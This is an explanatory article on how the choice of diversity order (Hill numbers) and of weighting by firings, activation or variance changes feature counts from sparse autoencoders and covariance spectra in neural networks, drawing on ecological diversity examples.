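# How the choice of diversity order changes conclusions about feature counts in neural networks

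## Features, dictionaries and shares of activity

An effective number is a count that can give rare items less weight than common ones. Ecologists use effective numbers to compare how many species live in different places, and neural network researchers use them to compare how many features or dimensions different networks use. The weight given to rare items depends on a setting called the order. At order 0, every item counts in full, however rare it is. As the order rises, rare items count for less. One network can have a higher count than another at order 0 and a lower count at order 2, so whether it "uses more features" depends on the order.

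### Activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. A layer with 512 neurons turns each input into a list of 512 activations. In a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the layer produces a new list for each token. Each list is a vector in a 512-dimensional space, and most attempts to count what a network represents start from this geometric description.

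A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions in the space of activations. They illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words in a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". One direction appears to encode gender and another royalty. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

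Some features may not be single directions. Researchers have found representations of days and months that form circles in a plane, though Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that several directions packed into one layer could produce the same circle. Counting methods still mostly assume that each feature is a direction.

Counting features is hard because one neuron can respond to several features, and one feature can be spread across several neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The layer also has a direction for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. No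 single neuron matches the direction, which has sizeable coefficients on 27 of them, so anyone inspecting the layer neuron by neuron would have missed it.

### More features than neurons

One explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature has to overlap with others, so a readout of one feature is also affected by the features it overlaps with. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

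Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one neuron. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, with probability *p*. The neuron's activation is

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

When *h* is 1, only the first feature is present, and when it is −1, only the second is. When *h* is 0, either both are present or neither is. The first feature can therefore be read as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*), where the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This readout fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*². If each feature appears on 1% of inputs, the readout fails on one input in 10,000 and accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are.

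Training can produce such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The experimenters knew the true features because they had made them up, but they warned that it was very unclear how far the results extend to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

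### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers therefore have to estimate the features of a trained network, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. It works in two steps. It multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix, adds an offset and applies the ReLU, which yields a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum

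*x*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

in which every *d* is a direction that the SAE has learned. The set of directions is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + |*z*₃| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total activation, so a latent stays active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The researcher chooses *λ*, and a larger value generally leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z* for each input. Both approaches depend on sparsity because, as Bricken and colleagues explain, recovering thousands of numbers from 512 is impossible in general but becomes feasible if nearly all of those thousands are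 zero.

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. For their layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with as few as 512 latents and as many as 131,072. The chosen size therefore gives no information about how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues make the same point by citing a remark from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. They use the word "latent" because each one is only a candidate for a feature and may not correspond to one that the network uses.

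Many latents are useless even as candidates because they never activate on any input. These dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction and receive no corrective signal during training, so they usually stay dead unless the researcher intervenes. Of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million were live, according to Shi and colleagues. In a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4, a training recipe designed to revive dead latents kept the dead fraction to 7%. Without such measures, the fraction can reach 90% in very wide dictionaries.

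The death rate also depends on the network, for reasons that have little to do with how many features it has. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on several models. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced most of the difference to dimensions whose activation is large and nearly constant across inputs. The constant part pushes some latents permanently below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero, and raises others so high that they are always among the *k* latents kept. Subtracting the average activation beforehand cut the dead fraction at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. The network was the same in both cases, so the number of live latents depends partly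 on data preparation and SAE training.

### Directions of variance

Researchers can also count dimensions without training an SAE. Jha and Reagen (2025) do this in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* for feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. They record a layer's activations on a batch of tokens, subtract each neuron's mean, and compute the covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. For a layer with *D* neurons, this matrix has *D* rows and *D* columns.

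The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary without correlation. Each has an eigenvalue, *λ*ᵢ, equal to the variance along that direction. (This *λ* has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty; both uses are standard.) Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives the direction's share of the total variance:

*p*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*_D)

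If a layer has two neurons, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9 and 1. The larger is the variance along the direction in which the neurons rise and fall together, and the smaller is the variance along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The two directions therefore have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the two neurons have equal variance.

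This method needs no choice of dictionary size or sparsity penalty, but it can't give more directions of variance than the layer has neurons, because a *D*-by-*D* matrix has *D* eigenvalues. A dictionary can have more latents than neurons, and researchers usually build it that way. In the example of two features in one neuron, the covariance matrix is a single number, so the method gives one direction with a share of 1, whatever the neuron encodes. An SAE with two latents, one pointing up and one pointing down, can separate the two features and gives each a share of one half.

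Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give this ceiling as their reason for counting latents instead of eigenvalues. The ceiling always holds for the activations of the neurons, but they also apply it to the covariance of the latents, where it can fail because the ReLU can raise the rank. In the one-neuron example, the covariance matrix of the two latents has two nonzero eigenvalues.

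Directions of variance are generally not features. Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, while features in superposition overlap, so the two sets of directions cannot all coincide. A count of variance directions measures how widely a layer's activity spreads through the space available to it, but we cannot use it to tell whether the layer holds more features than neurons.

### Shares, in networks and in forests

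To get shares from latents, Bereska and colleagues add up each latent's activation over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If three latents have totals of 60, 30 and 10, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A dead latent has a share of zero. Like the variance shares, these shares are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

A forest survey produces such a list too. Botanists identify every tree in their plots and divide the number of trees of each species by the total number of trees. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* denotes the relative abundances of the species in a community by *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which sum to 1. It defines an effective number as the size of an imaginary community of equally common species with the same diversity, a definition that also works for items that are not alive.

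| | Item | Amount behind its share | Most items possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest survey | species | number of trees | no fixed limit |
| Sparse autoencoder | latent | summed activation | dictionary size |
| Covariance of activations | direction of variance | eigenvalue | number of neurons |

Tropical forests show why the treatment of rare items matters. *Consistent patterns of common species across tropical tree communities* (Cooper, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,003,805 trees at 1,568 locations in Africa, Amazonia and Southeast Asia, and estimated that between 2.2% and 2.3% of the species in each region make up half of its trees. Counting every species in such a forest therefore means counting mostly rare ones, while a count that favours common species better reflects the trees a visitor would see.

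The shares also depend on which quantity is added up. *Hyperdominance in Amazonian forest carbon cycling* reports that, of 3,458 identified species, 283 account for half of the stems but 182 account for half of the biomass, because a few large trees can outweigh many small ones. In a network, counting how often each latent activates can likewise give different shares from summing how strongly it activates.

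The comparison between species and features has limits. Each tree belongs to one species, but a single token can activate many latents at different strengths, so a latent's share is a share of total activation rather than of individuals. Botanists can also re-examine a tree to check its species. The corresponding check for a latent is whether the network uses the feature, which can't be determined from a list of shares. Effective numbers can be calculated from the shares even if some of the latents would fail that check.

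The choice of count can make a large difference. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Bereska and colleagues counted about 21,000 active latents, but their entropy-based count was 5,600. A hypothetical second network with 15,000 active latents and an entropy-based count of 7,000 would have fewer features than Pythia's layer by the first count and more by the second.

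## One formula for three counts, and when they disagree

The two counts for Pythia-70M come from one formula with the order set to 0 and then to 1. In *Diversity and evenness*, Hill (1973) showed that the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index all belong to a continuous family of measures.

### From an average share to a count

When ten features are equally active, each has a share of 0.1, and dividing 1 by 0.1 gives 10, the number of features. When the shares are unequal, we can divide 1 by an average share. The order determines which kind of average to use.

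Take again the three latents with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose we pick a unit of activation at random and write down the share of the latent it came from. We write down 0.6 with probability 0.6, 0.3 with probability 0.3 and 0.1 with probability 0.1. The ordinary (arithmetic) average of these results is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

and 1 divided by 0.46 is 2.17. By this count, the three latents are worth 2.17 equally active ones.

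The arithmetic average belongs to a larger family, the power means. To take a power mean with exponent *t*, we raise every value to the power *t*, average the results and raise that average to the power 1/*t*. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean and an exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean. For the count of order *q*, the exponent is *q* − 1, so the average share is

(*p*₁ · *p*₁^(q−1) + *p*₂ · *p*₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(q−1)) = (*p*₁^q + *p*₂^q + …)^(1/(q−1))

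The first factor in each product is the probability of drawing that share. Taking the reciprocal changes the sign of the outer exponent, which gives Hill's formula:

*D*_q = (*p*₁^q + *p*₂^q + *p*₃^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

Only items with a share above zero enter the sum, so dead latents have no effect at any order.

At *q* = 1 the outer exponent would be 1/0, so we need a limit. The logarithm of the formula is

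ln *D*_q = ln(*p*₁^q + *p*₂^q + …) / (1 − *q*)

As *q* approaches 1, the sum of the shares inside the logarithm approaches 1, so the top and the bottom of the fraction both approach 0. L'Hôpital's rule allows us to replace each with its derivative with respect to *q*. At *q* = 1, the derivative of the top is *p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …, and the derivative of the bottom is −1. The limit is therefore

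*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

This is Shannon's entropy, and the order-1 count is its exponential, e^*H*.

| Order | Average used | Count | Result for shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmonic mean | number of items with any share | 3 |
| 1 | geometric mean | exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.45 |
| 2 | arithmetic mean | 1 / sum of squared shares | 2.17 |
| infinity | maximum | 1 / largest share | 1.67 |

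Of the four counts, only the order-0 count can jump. If a latent's share falls from 0.0001 to 0, the order-0 count drops by one, while the other three barely change. The order-2 count is the average number of random pairs of activation units we need to draw to get a pair from the same latent. The probability that a pair matches is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.46, so we need 2.17 pairs on average. The order-infinity count depends only on the largest share.

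Researchers who work with directions of variance use the same formulas under other names. They call the order-1 count the soft rank or effective rank, and the order-2 count the hard rank or participation ratio. The earlier two-neuron layer, with variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1, has a soft rank of 1.38 and a hard rank of 1.22.

In the table, the count falls as the order rises. It can never rise, because a power mean never falls when its exponent increases, and a larger average share means a smaller count. For two positive exponents *s* < *t*, *x*^t equals (*x*^s)^(*t*/*s*). Since *t*/*s* is greater than 1, raising a number to this power is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upward, so the average of the outputs is at least the output of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of *x*^t is therefore at least (the average of *x*^s)^(*t*/*s*), and taking the *t*-th root of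 both sides shows that the power mean with exponent *t* is at least the one with exponent *s*. A similar argument works for negative exponents, and continuity joins the two cases at zero.

The count stays the same at every order only if all the nonzero shares are equal. Otherwise it falls as the order increases, sometimes steeply. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives the example of the eight species of great apes. Humans make up 99.99% of the individuals, so the count drops from 8 at order 0 to almost exactly 1 at orders 1 and 2.

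### Doubling

If every species in a community is split into two equally common species, the community's effective number doubles at every order. This property makes statements such as "twice as many features" meaningful for effective numbers. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) illustrates it by imagining that ecologists reclassify the males and females of every species as separate species, in equal numbers.

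In the proof, each item with share *p* becomes two items with share *p*/2, so its contribution to the sum changes from *p*^q to 2(*p*/2)^q, which equals 2^(1−q) · *p*^q. The sum is therefore multiplied by 2^(1−q), and the outer exponent 1/(1−*q*) turns this factor into 2. Taking the limit as *q* approaches 1 gives the result for order 1.

Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Their entropies, using base-2 logarithms, are 3 and 4, because doubling any community adds exactly 1 to its entropy instead of doubling it. The Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, rises from 0.875 to 0.9375, because every doubling halves its distance to 1. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore looks negligible but corresponds to an increase from 50 effective species to 100. Jost similarly warns that a fall in entropy from 4.5 to 4.1, using natural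 logarithms, is a fall from 90 effective species to 60.

Converting an index into an effective number does not change how networks rank, because the order-1 count, which is the exponential of entropy, rises whenever entropy rises, and the order-2 count rises whenever the Gini–Simpson index rises. The ranking can change, however, when values are averaged across layers. Suppose one network has two layers with 1 and 100 equally active features, and another has two layers with 20 each. The first has the higher average count (50.5 against 20), but the second has the higher average entropy (3.0 against 2.3).

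Not all ecologists want a measure that doubles when the number of equally common species doubles. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, accept that for conservation a community of 100 equally common species should count as twice as diverse as one of 50. But they argue that many ecological processes are not linear, and that a sixth species may matter much more to a community than a 501st. Entropy reflects this, since with *S* equally common species it grows at a rate of 1/*S* per added species. The Gini–Simpson index grows at a rate of 1/*S*², and every effective number at a rate of 1. Their objection concerns how diversity affects an ecosystem, and it could apply to networks if someone wanted to predict performance, where each extra feature may also help less than the last. It has less force for counting the features a network uses, since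 that count ought to double when the number of features does.

### Three networks and three winners

Three invented networks show how much the choice of order can matter. Network A has 10 features with a share of 0.1 each. Network B has one feature with a share of 0.4 and 60 with a share of 0.01 each. Network C has one feature with a share of 0.8 and 100 with a share of 0.002 each.

| Network | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
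|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | **10** | **10** |
| B | 61 | **22.9** | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| C | **101** | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

C has the most features at order 0, B at order 1 and A at order 2. C has about ten times as many features as A at order 0, but less than a sixth as many at order 2.

The terms in B's sums show where its features drop out. At order 1, the entropy is

0.4 × ln(1/0.4) + 60 × 0.01 × ln(1/0.01) = 0.37 + 2.76 = 3.13

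and the exponential of 3.13 is 22.9. The 60 rare features supply most of this total. At order 2, the sum of squares is

0.4² + 60 × 0.01² = 0.16 + 0.006 = 0.166

and its reciprocal is 6.0. The rare features still hold 60% of the activity, but they contribute less than 4% of the sum.

One large share therefore caps the order-2 count. B's largest feature alone adds 0.16 to the sum of squares, so the count can't exceed 1/0.16, or 6.25, even if the remaining activity were spread over a million features. The order-1 count, by contrast, would grow without limit if the number of rare features grew while their total share stayed at 0.6.

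The diversity profile, which plots the count against the order, shows where the ranking of the networks changes. A's profile is a horizontal line at 10, while B's and C's slope downward. C's profile is the highest until it crosses B's at an order of about 0.33. B's is then the highest until it crosses A's near 1.5, and A's is the highest after that. A researcher who calculated only the order-2 counts would not see the other two rankings.

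Ecologists met this problem long before neural network researchers. In *DivOrd 1.50*, Tóthmérész (1993) compared two artificial communities of 100 individuals each. One has five species, with 33, 29, 28, 5 and 5 individuals, and the other has six, with 42, 30, 10, 8, 5 and 5. Shannon's entropy is higher for the six-species community (1.4574 against 1.3808), but Simpson's index, adjusted for sample size, is higher for the five-species community (0.7309 against 0.7194). Pisces Conservation's software help page, *Diversity ordering*, credits the example to his 1995 article, but it had already appeared in *DivOrd 1.50*.

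The six-species community has effective numbers of 6, 4.3 and 3.5 species at orders 0, 1 and 2, and the five-species community has 5, 4.0 and 3.6. Their profiles cross at an order of about 1.6. These differences are much smaller than those between networks A, B and C, so a reversal can occur without an extreme list of shares. A reversal may also matter little, since these communities differ by less than 5% at order 2.

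Diversity rankings also reverse in real communities. Tóthmérész and a colleague compared cattle-grazed and ungrazed parts of a sandy grassland in eastern Hungary. They found 36 species in the grazed part and 33 in the ungrazed part, but Shannon's entropy was 2.2269 with grazing and 2.2757 without, or about 9.3 and 9.7 effective species. The grazed part was more diverse in rare species and the ungrazed part in common ones. Whether moderate grazing appeared to increase diversity therefore depended on whether one counted species or calculated entropy.

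This grassland is not unusual. Leinster examined published counts at orders 0, 1 and 2 for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. Of the 120 possible pairs of sites, at least 53 have profiles that cross. The true number could be higher, since comparing profiles at only three orders can miss some crossings.

Tóthmérész calls two communities "non-comparable" in diversity if their profiles cross, though we can still compare their counts at any single order. In a later article, *DivOrd 1.60. Diversity Ordering* (1994), he explains that when profiles cross, one community is more diverse in its rare species and the other in its dominant ones. For networks, we can likewise say that one is more diverse in its rarely used features and the other in its heavily used ones, which is more informative than saying that one network has more features.

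### When every order agrees

No choice of order can reverse a ranking if one list of shares majorizes the other. This means that, for every *k*, its *k* largest shares add up to at least as much as the other's *k* largest, with zeros added to the shorter list if their lengths differ. The majorizing list is more concentrated, and its count is never higher than the other's at any order from 0 upward.

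Tóthmérész's article includes a third community, with seven species and 32, 21, 16, 12, 9, 6 and 4 individuals. The running totals for all three communities are:

| Largest species included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-species community | 33 | 62 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six-species community | 42 | 72 | 82 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Seven-species community | 32 | 53 | 69 | 81 | 90 | 96 | 100 |

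The running totals of the seven-species community never exceed those of the other two, so both of the others majorize it. Its counts at orders 0, 1 and 2 are 7, 5.8 and 5.0, each higher than the other communities' counts at the same order. The running totals of the five-species and six-species communities cross at the third species, so neither majorizes the other.

The proof uses transfers that move some activity from a larger share to a smaller one without making the smaller one exceed the larger. If one list majorizes another, a finite number of these transfers turns the first into the second. At each step, we take an item whose share is still too large and the next item after it whose share is too small, and move activity from the former to the latter until at least one reaches its target. Each step brings at least one more item to its target, so the process ends.

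It remains to show that a transfer never lowers the count:

- At orders above 1, *x*^q is convex. Making two shares more equal therefore lowers the sum of the *p*^q, and the negative outer exponent turns a lower sum into a higher count.
- Between orders 0 and 1, *x*^q is concave (its graph curves downward), so the transfer raises the sum. The outer exponent is positive, and the count rises.
- At order 1, the function −*x* ln *x* is also concave, so the entropy rises.
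- At order 0, the transfer can bring a silent item into use, but it cannot silence an active one.

Majorization is easy to test. Tóthmérész's program DivOrd can plot 1 minus each running total, a method he calls right-tail-sum diversity. If one list's curve is never below the other's, the other list majorizes it. Comparing two networks this way requires only their sorted shares and covers every order at once.

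The test fails for every pair among networks A, B and C. The four largest features hold 43% of the activity in B and 40% in A, but the five largest hold 44% in B and 50% in A. The largest feature holds 80% of the activity in C and 40% in B, but B's running total equals C's at the 51st feature and then exceeds it.

A failed test does not prove that a reversal exists. Majorization is sufficient for agreement at every order, but it is not necessary. Consider these two lists, which are known from quantum information theory:

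- 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1
- 0.5, 0.25, 0.25

The largest share is bigger in the second list, but the two largest shares add up to 0.75 there and 0.8 in the first list, so neither list majorizes the other. Still, the first list has the higher count at every order: 4 against 3 at order 0, 3.3 against 2.8 at order 1, and 2.9 against 2.7 at order 2.

To show that this holds for all the orders in between and above, we can split every item in both lists into two parts, one with 60% of its share and the other with 40%. This multiplies both sums of *p*^q by the same factor, 0.6^q + 0.4^q, so it can't change which list has the higher count. The lists become:

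- 0.24, 0.24, 0.16, 0.16, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04, 0.04
- 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10

After the split, the running totals of the second are at least as large as those of the first at every step, so the second majorizes the first. The ranking is therefore the same at every order, and it must have been the same before the split.

### Profiles that cross twice

Two networks can have the same ranking at orders 0 and 2 but a different ranking at order 1. To construct an example, we add 100 rarely used features to network A. The extended network has 10 features with a share of 0.0999 each and 100 with a share of 0.00001 each, so the extra features account for only 0.1% of the activity in total.

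| Network | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with a rare tail | **110** | 10.1 | **10.0** |
| B | 61 | **22.9** | 6.0 |

The extended network has more features than B at orders 0 and 2, but fewer than half as many at order 1. The two profiles cross near orders 0.1 and 1.5. The extended network's count is higher at order 0 because of its tail, and at order 2 because B's one large feature lowers B's count. At order 1, these effects are too small to offset B's 60 features with a share of 0.01 each.

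If B gained an even longer tail of even rarer features, it would take back the lead at order 0. If those features were rare enough, B's counts would hardly change except at orders very close to 0, so the two existing crossings would remain and there would be three in all. Another tail for A would add a fourth. This agrees with Leinster, who says that two profiles can in principle cross any number of times, although he adds that profiles from experimental data typically cross at most once.

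Counts at a few orders can therefore prove that a reversal exists but can't rule one out, while the complete profile can do both. Leinster proves that two lists of shares with the same profile are identical except for the order of their items, so the profile loses only the information about which share belongs to which feature.

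## What the shares measure: frequency, magnitude or variance

A diversity profile describes a list of shares completely, but the list depends on whether the researcher measures frequency, magnitude or variance. This choice can reverse a comparison between two networks even if the diversity order stays fixed.

### Three ways to weigh a latent

Let *z*ᵢ(*s*) be the activation of latent *i* on token *s*. We can measure how much the latent is used in at least three ways:

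- firings: the number of tokens on which *z*ᵢ(*s*) is above zero
- summed activation: *z*ᵢ(1) + *z*ᵢ(2) + *z*ᵢ(3) + …
- summed squared activation: *z*ᵢ(1)² + *z*ᵢ(2)² + *z*ᵢ(3)² + …

In each case, the latent's share is its own total, *a*ᵢ, divided by the total for all latents:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + …)

Suppose one latent fires on 100 tokens with strength 1, and another fires on 10 tokens with strength 10.

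| What we add up | Frequent latent | Strong latent | Shares | Order-1 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 100 | 10 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1.36 |
| Summed activation | 100 | 100 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Summed squared activation | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 1.36 |

The frequent latent accounts for most of the firings, and the strong latent for most of the squared activation. The order-0 count is 2 in all three rows, because any latent that fires has a share above zero in each.

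Summed and squared activations are comparable between latents only if their dictionary directions have the same length. Otherwise, doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its activations would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the latent's share.

Foresters can likewise count the stems of each species or add up its basal area, the cross-sectional area of its trunks, which grows with the square of their diameter. If a plot has 100 saplings of one species, each 1 cm thick, and 10 trees of another, each 10 cm thick, the saplings have ten times as many stems but a tenth of the basal area. These are the same numbers as for the two latents. In grassland, where individual plants are often hard to tell apart, botanists may instead estimate cover, the fraction of the ground beneath each species.

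Biomass gives another list, as in the Amazonian survey described earlier, where fewer species made up half of the biomass than half of the stems. Stem counts are better for predicting which species a visitor will meet, and biomass is better for finding which species store the carbon.

### What squaring does to a count

Network B from the previous section has one feature with a share of 0.4 and 60 with a share of 0.01 each. The squares of these shares are 0.16 and 0.0001, and all 61 squares add up to 0.166. Dividing each square by this total gives a new share of 0.964 for the large feature and 0.0006 for each of the others. B's order-1 count falls from 22.9 to 1.35. Network A, which has ten equal features, stays at 10 because equal shares remain equal after squaring. Squaring the shares therefore changes B's order-1 count from more than twice A's to less than a seventh of it.

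Squaring acts like raising the order because Hill's formula already raises each share to the power *q*. If we square the shares first, the formula raises the original shares to the power 2*q*. The link is exact at order ½. Let *S* be the sum of the squared shares, so that the new shares are *p*ᵢ²/*S*. Their order-½ count is

(*p*₁/√*S* + *p*₂/√*S* + …)² = (1/√*S*)² = 1/*S*

which is the order-2 count of the original shares. Since a count never rises with the order, the order-1 count of the squared shares can't exceed the order-2 count of the original ones. For B, these are 1.35 and 6.0. Squaring the shares and staying at order 1 is thus at least as harsh on rare features as moving to order 2.

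For latents, however, squaring each activation is not the same as squaring the shares. Suppose B's shares come from summed activation. If its large feature fires 40 times as often as each of the others but equally strongly, then counting firings, summing activations and summing squared activations all give the same shares, and the order-1 count is 22.9. If all 61 features fire equally often but the large one fires 40 times as strongly, the order-1 count is 61 using firings, 22.9 using summed activations and 1.35 using summed squared activations.

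Squaring the activations can also raise the count. If the frequent latent in the first example fired on 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the two latents' activations would sum to 1,000 and 100, but their squared activations would each sum to 1,000. The order-1 count would be 1.36 by summed activation and 2 by summed squared activation.

### The case for summed activation

Bereska and colleagues use summed activation because of how they train their SAEs. The sparsity penalty increases by *λ* for every unit of activation, so they treat total activation as a budget for which the latents compete, and a latent's share is its fraction of that total. They reject firing counts because these ignore how strongly a latent activates, and peak activation because it ignores how often. They reject squared activation because it gives too much weight to outliers and, in their view, breaks the linear connection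 between activation and reconstruction.

Their supporting derivation contains an error. Take a latent whose direction has length 1, and let *c* be the component, along that direction, of whatever the other latents leave unexplained. The part of the training objective that depends on this latent's activation *z* is

*z*² − 2*cz* + *λz*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *z* = *c* − *λ*/2 for an active latent. Bereska and colleagues instead have the size of *c* divided by *λ*, and conclude from this that activation measures a latent's marginal contribution to the reconstruction. But the marginal contribution is the same for every active latent. At the optimum, a small increase in activation would reduce the error by *λ* per unit, which equals the penalty it would add.

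We can also calculate the latent's whole contribution. Substituting *c* = *z* + *λ*/2 shows that the latent reduces the reconstruction error by *z*² + *λz*. The penalty takes back *λz*, which leaves a net gain of *z*². Summed activation therefore measures what a latent costs, and summed squared activation measures how much it improves the objective. The budget interpretation survives as an account of costs, but the claim that squaring breaks the connection to reconstruction does not. (This calculation holds the other latents fixed and assumes that *z* is optimal for each input, which an SAE's one-step encoder achieves only approximately.)

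The penalty also distorts the shares, because it subtracts the same amount from weak and strong activations. With *λ* = 0.4, components of 1 and 0.3 become activations of 0.8 and 0.1, so their ratio rises from about 3 to 8. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this effect shrinkage bias and proposes the average activation per active latent as one way to measure it.

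Many SAEs have no such penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes one that keeps the 32 largest of 4,096 activations for each token. Latents compete for those 32 places, with no penalty on activation strength, so the budget argument implies that the shares should be based on how often each latent fires. The same goes for JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs of this type whose training penalised the average number of active latents per token, regardless of their strength.

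Bereska and colleagues suggest that their framework could also cover SAEs that keep the *k* largest activations. Their formula can be applied to any SAE, but without the penalty they need another reason to prefer summed activation. When *λ* = 0, a latent with an optimal activation reduces the error by exactly *z*², which favours squared activation as a measure of contribution to the reconstruction.

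Counting firings includes latents that are active but negligible. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports both the number of active latents on each input and how many of the strongest ones are needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. This kind of count also depends on how features are weighted. With network B's original shares, 36 features are needed to reach 75% and 56 to reach 95%, but after squaring, the largest feature alone exceeds both thresholds.

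None of these weights directly measures how much the network relies on a feature. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may reconstruct details that are irrelevant to the network's computation. Size and importance can be only loosely related, as an experiment on individual coordinates rather than latents shows. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the vector of 1,152 numbers that specifies which kind of image a generator should produce. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Setting the 448 smallest coordinates to zero at every step barely changed FID (7.21 against 7.17). Removing the eight largest ruined the images and raised FID to 524, but removing only the two largest raised it to just 7.85. Squaring the magnitudes would have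 given those two coordinates an even greater share.

### Singular values or their squares

For directions of variance, the choice is between standard deviations and variances. Put the activations in a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The singular values of this matrix, *σ*ᵢ, are proportional to the standard deviations along the directions of variance. Their squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The shares can therefore be either

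*p*ᵢ = *σ*ᵢ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …) or *p*ᵢ = *σ*ᵢ² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …)

The second list is the squares of the first, divided by the sum of those squares, so the calculation for network B applies without the caveat about frequency and strength. If two layers had singular values in proportion to the shares of A and B, the order-1 count would be higher for B when computed from singular values but higher for A when computed from eigenvalues.

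Both versions are called "effective rank". *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines it as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, without squaring them. The formula uses standard-deviation shares for a matrix of activations but variance shares for their covariance matrix, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are already variances.

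*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to the activations themselves. The measure is meant to predict, without labelled images, how useful an image network's representations will be for later tasks, and the paper tests it on 110 models. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to a covariance matrix, after subtracting the mean and rescaling each token's vector to length 1. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) also uses variance shares, but calls the result the effective dimension.

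The name RankMe is used for measures calculated from different quantities. Jha and Reagen cite RankMe for their soft rank, which they calculate from eigenvalues. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) and *Logic Before Language* (2026) both define RankMe with eigenvalues. Evidence that the original measure predicts performance does not automatically apply to these versions, because squaring the singular values can change which of two networks has the higher count.

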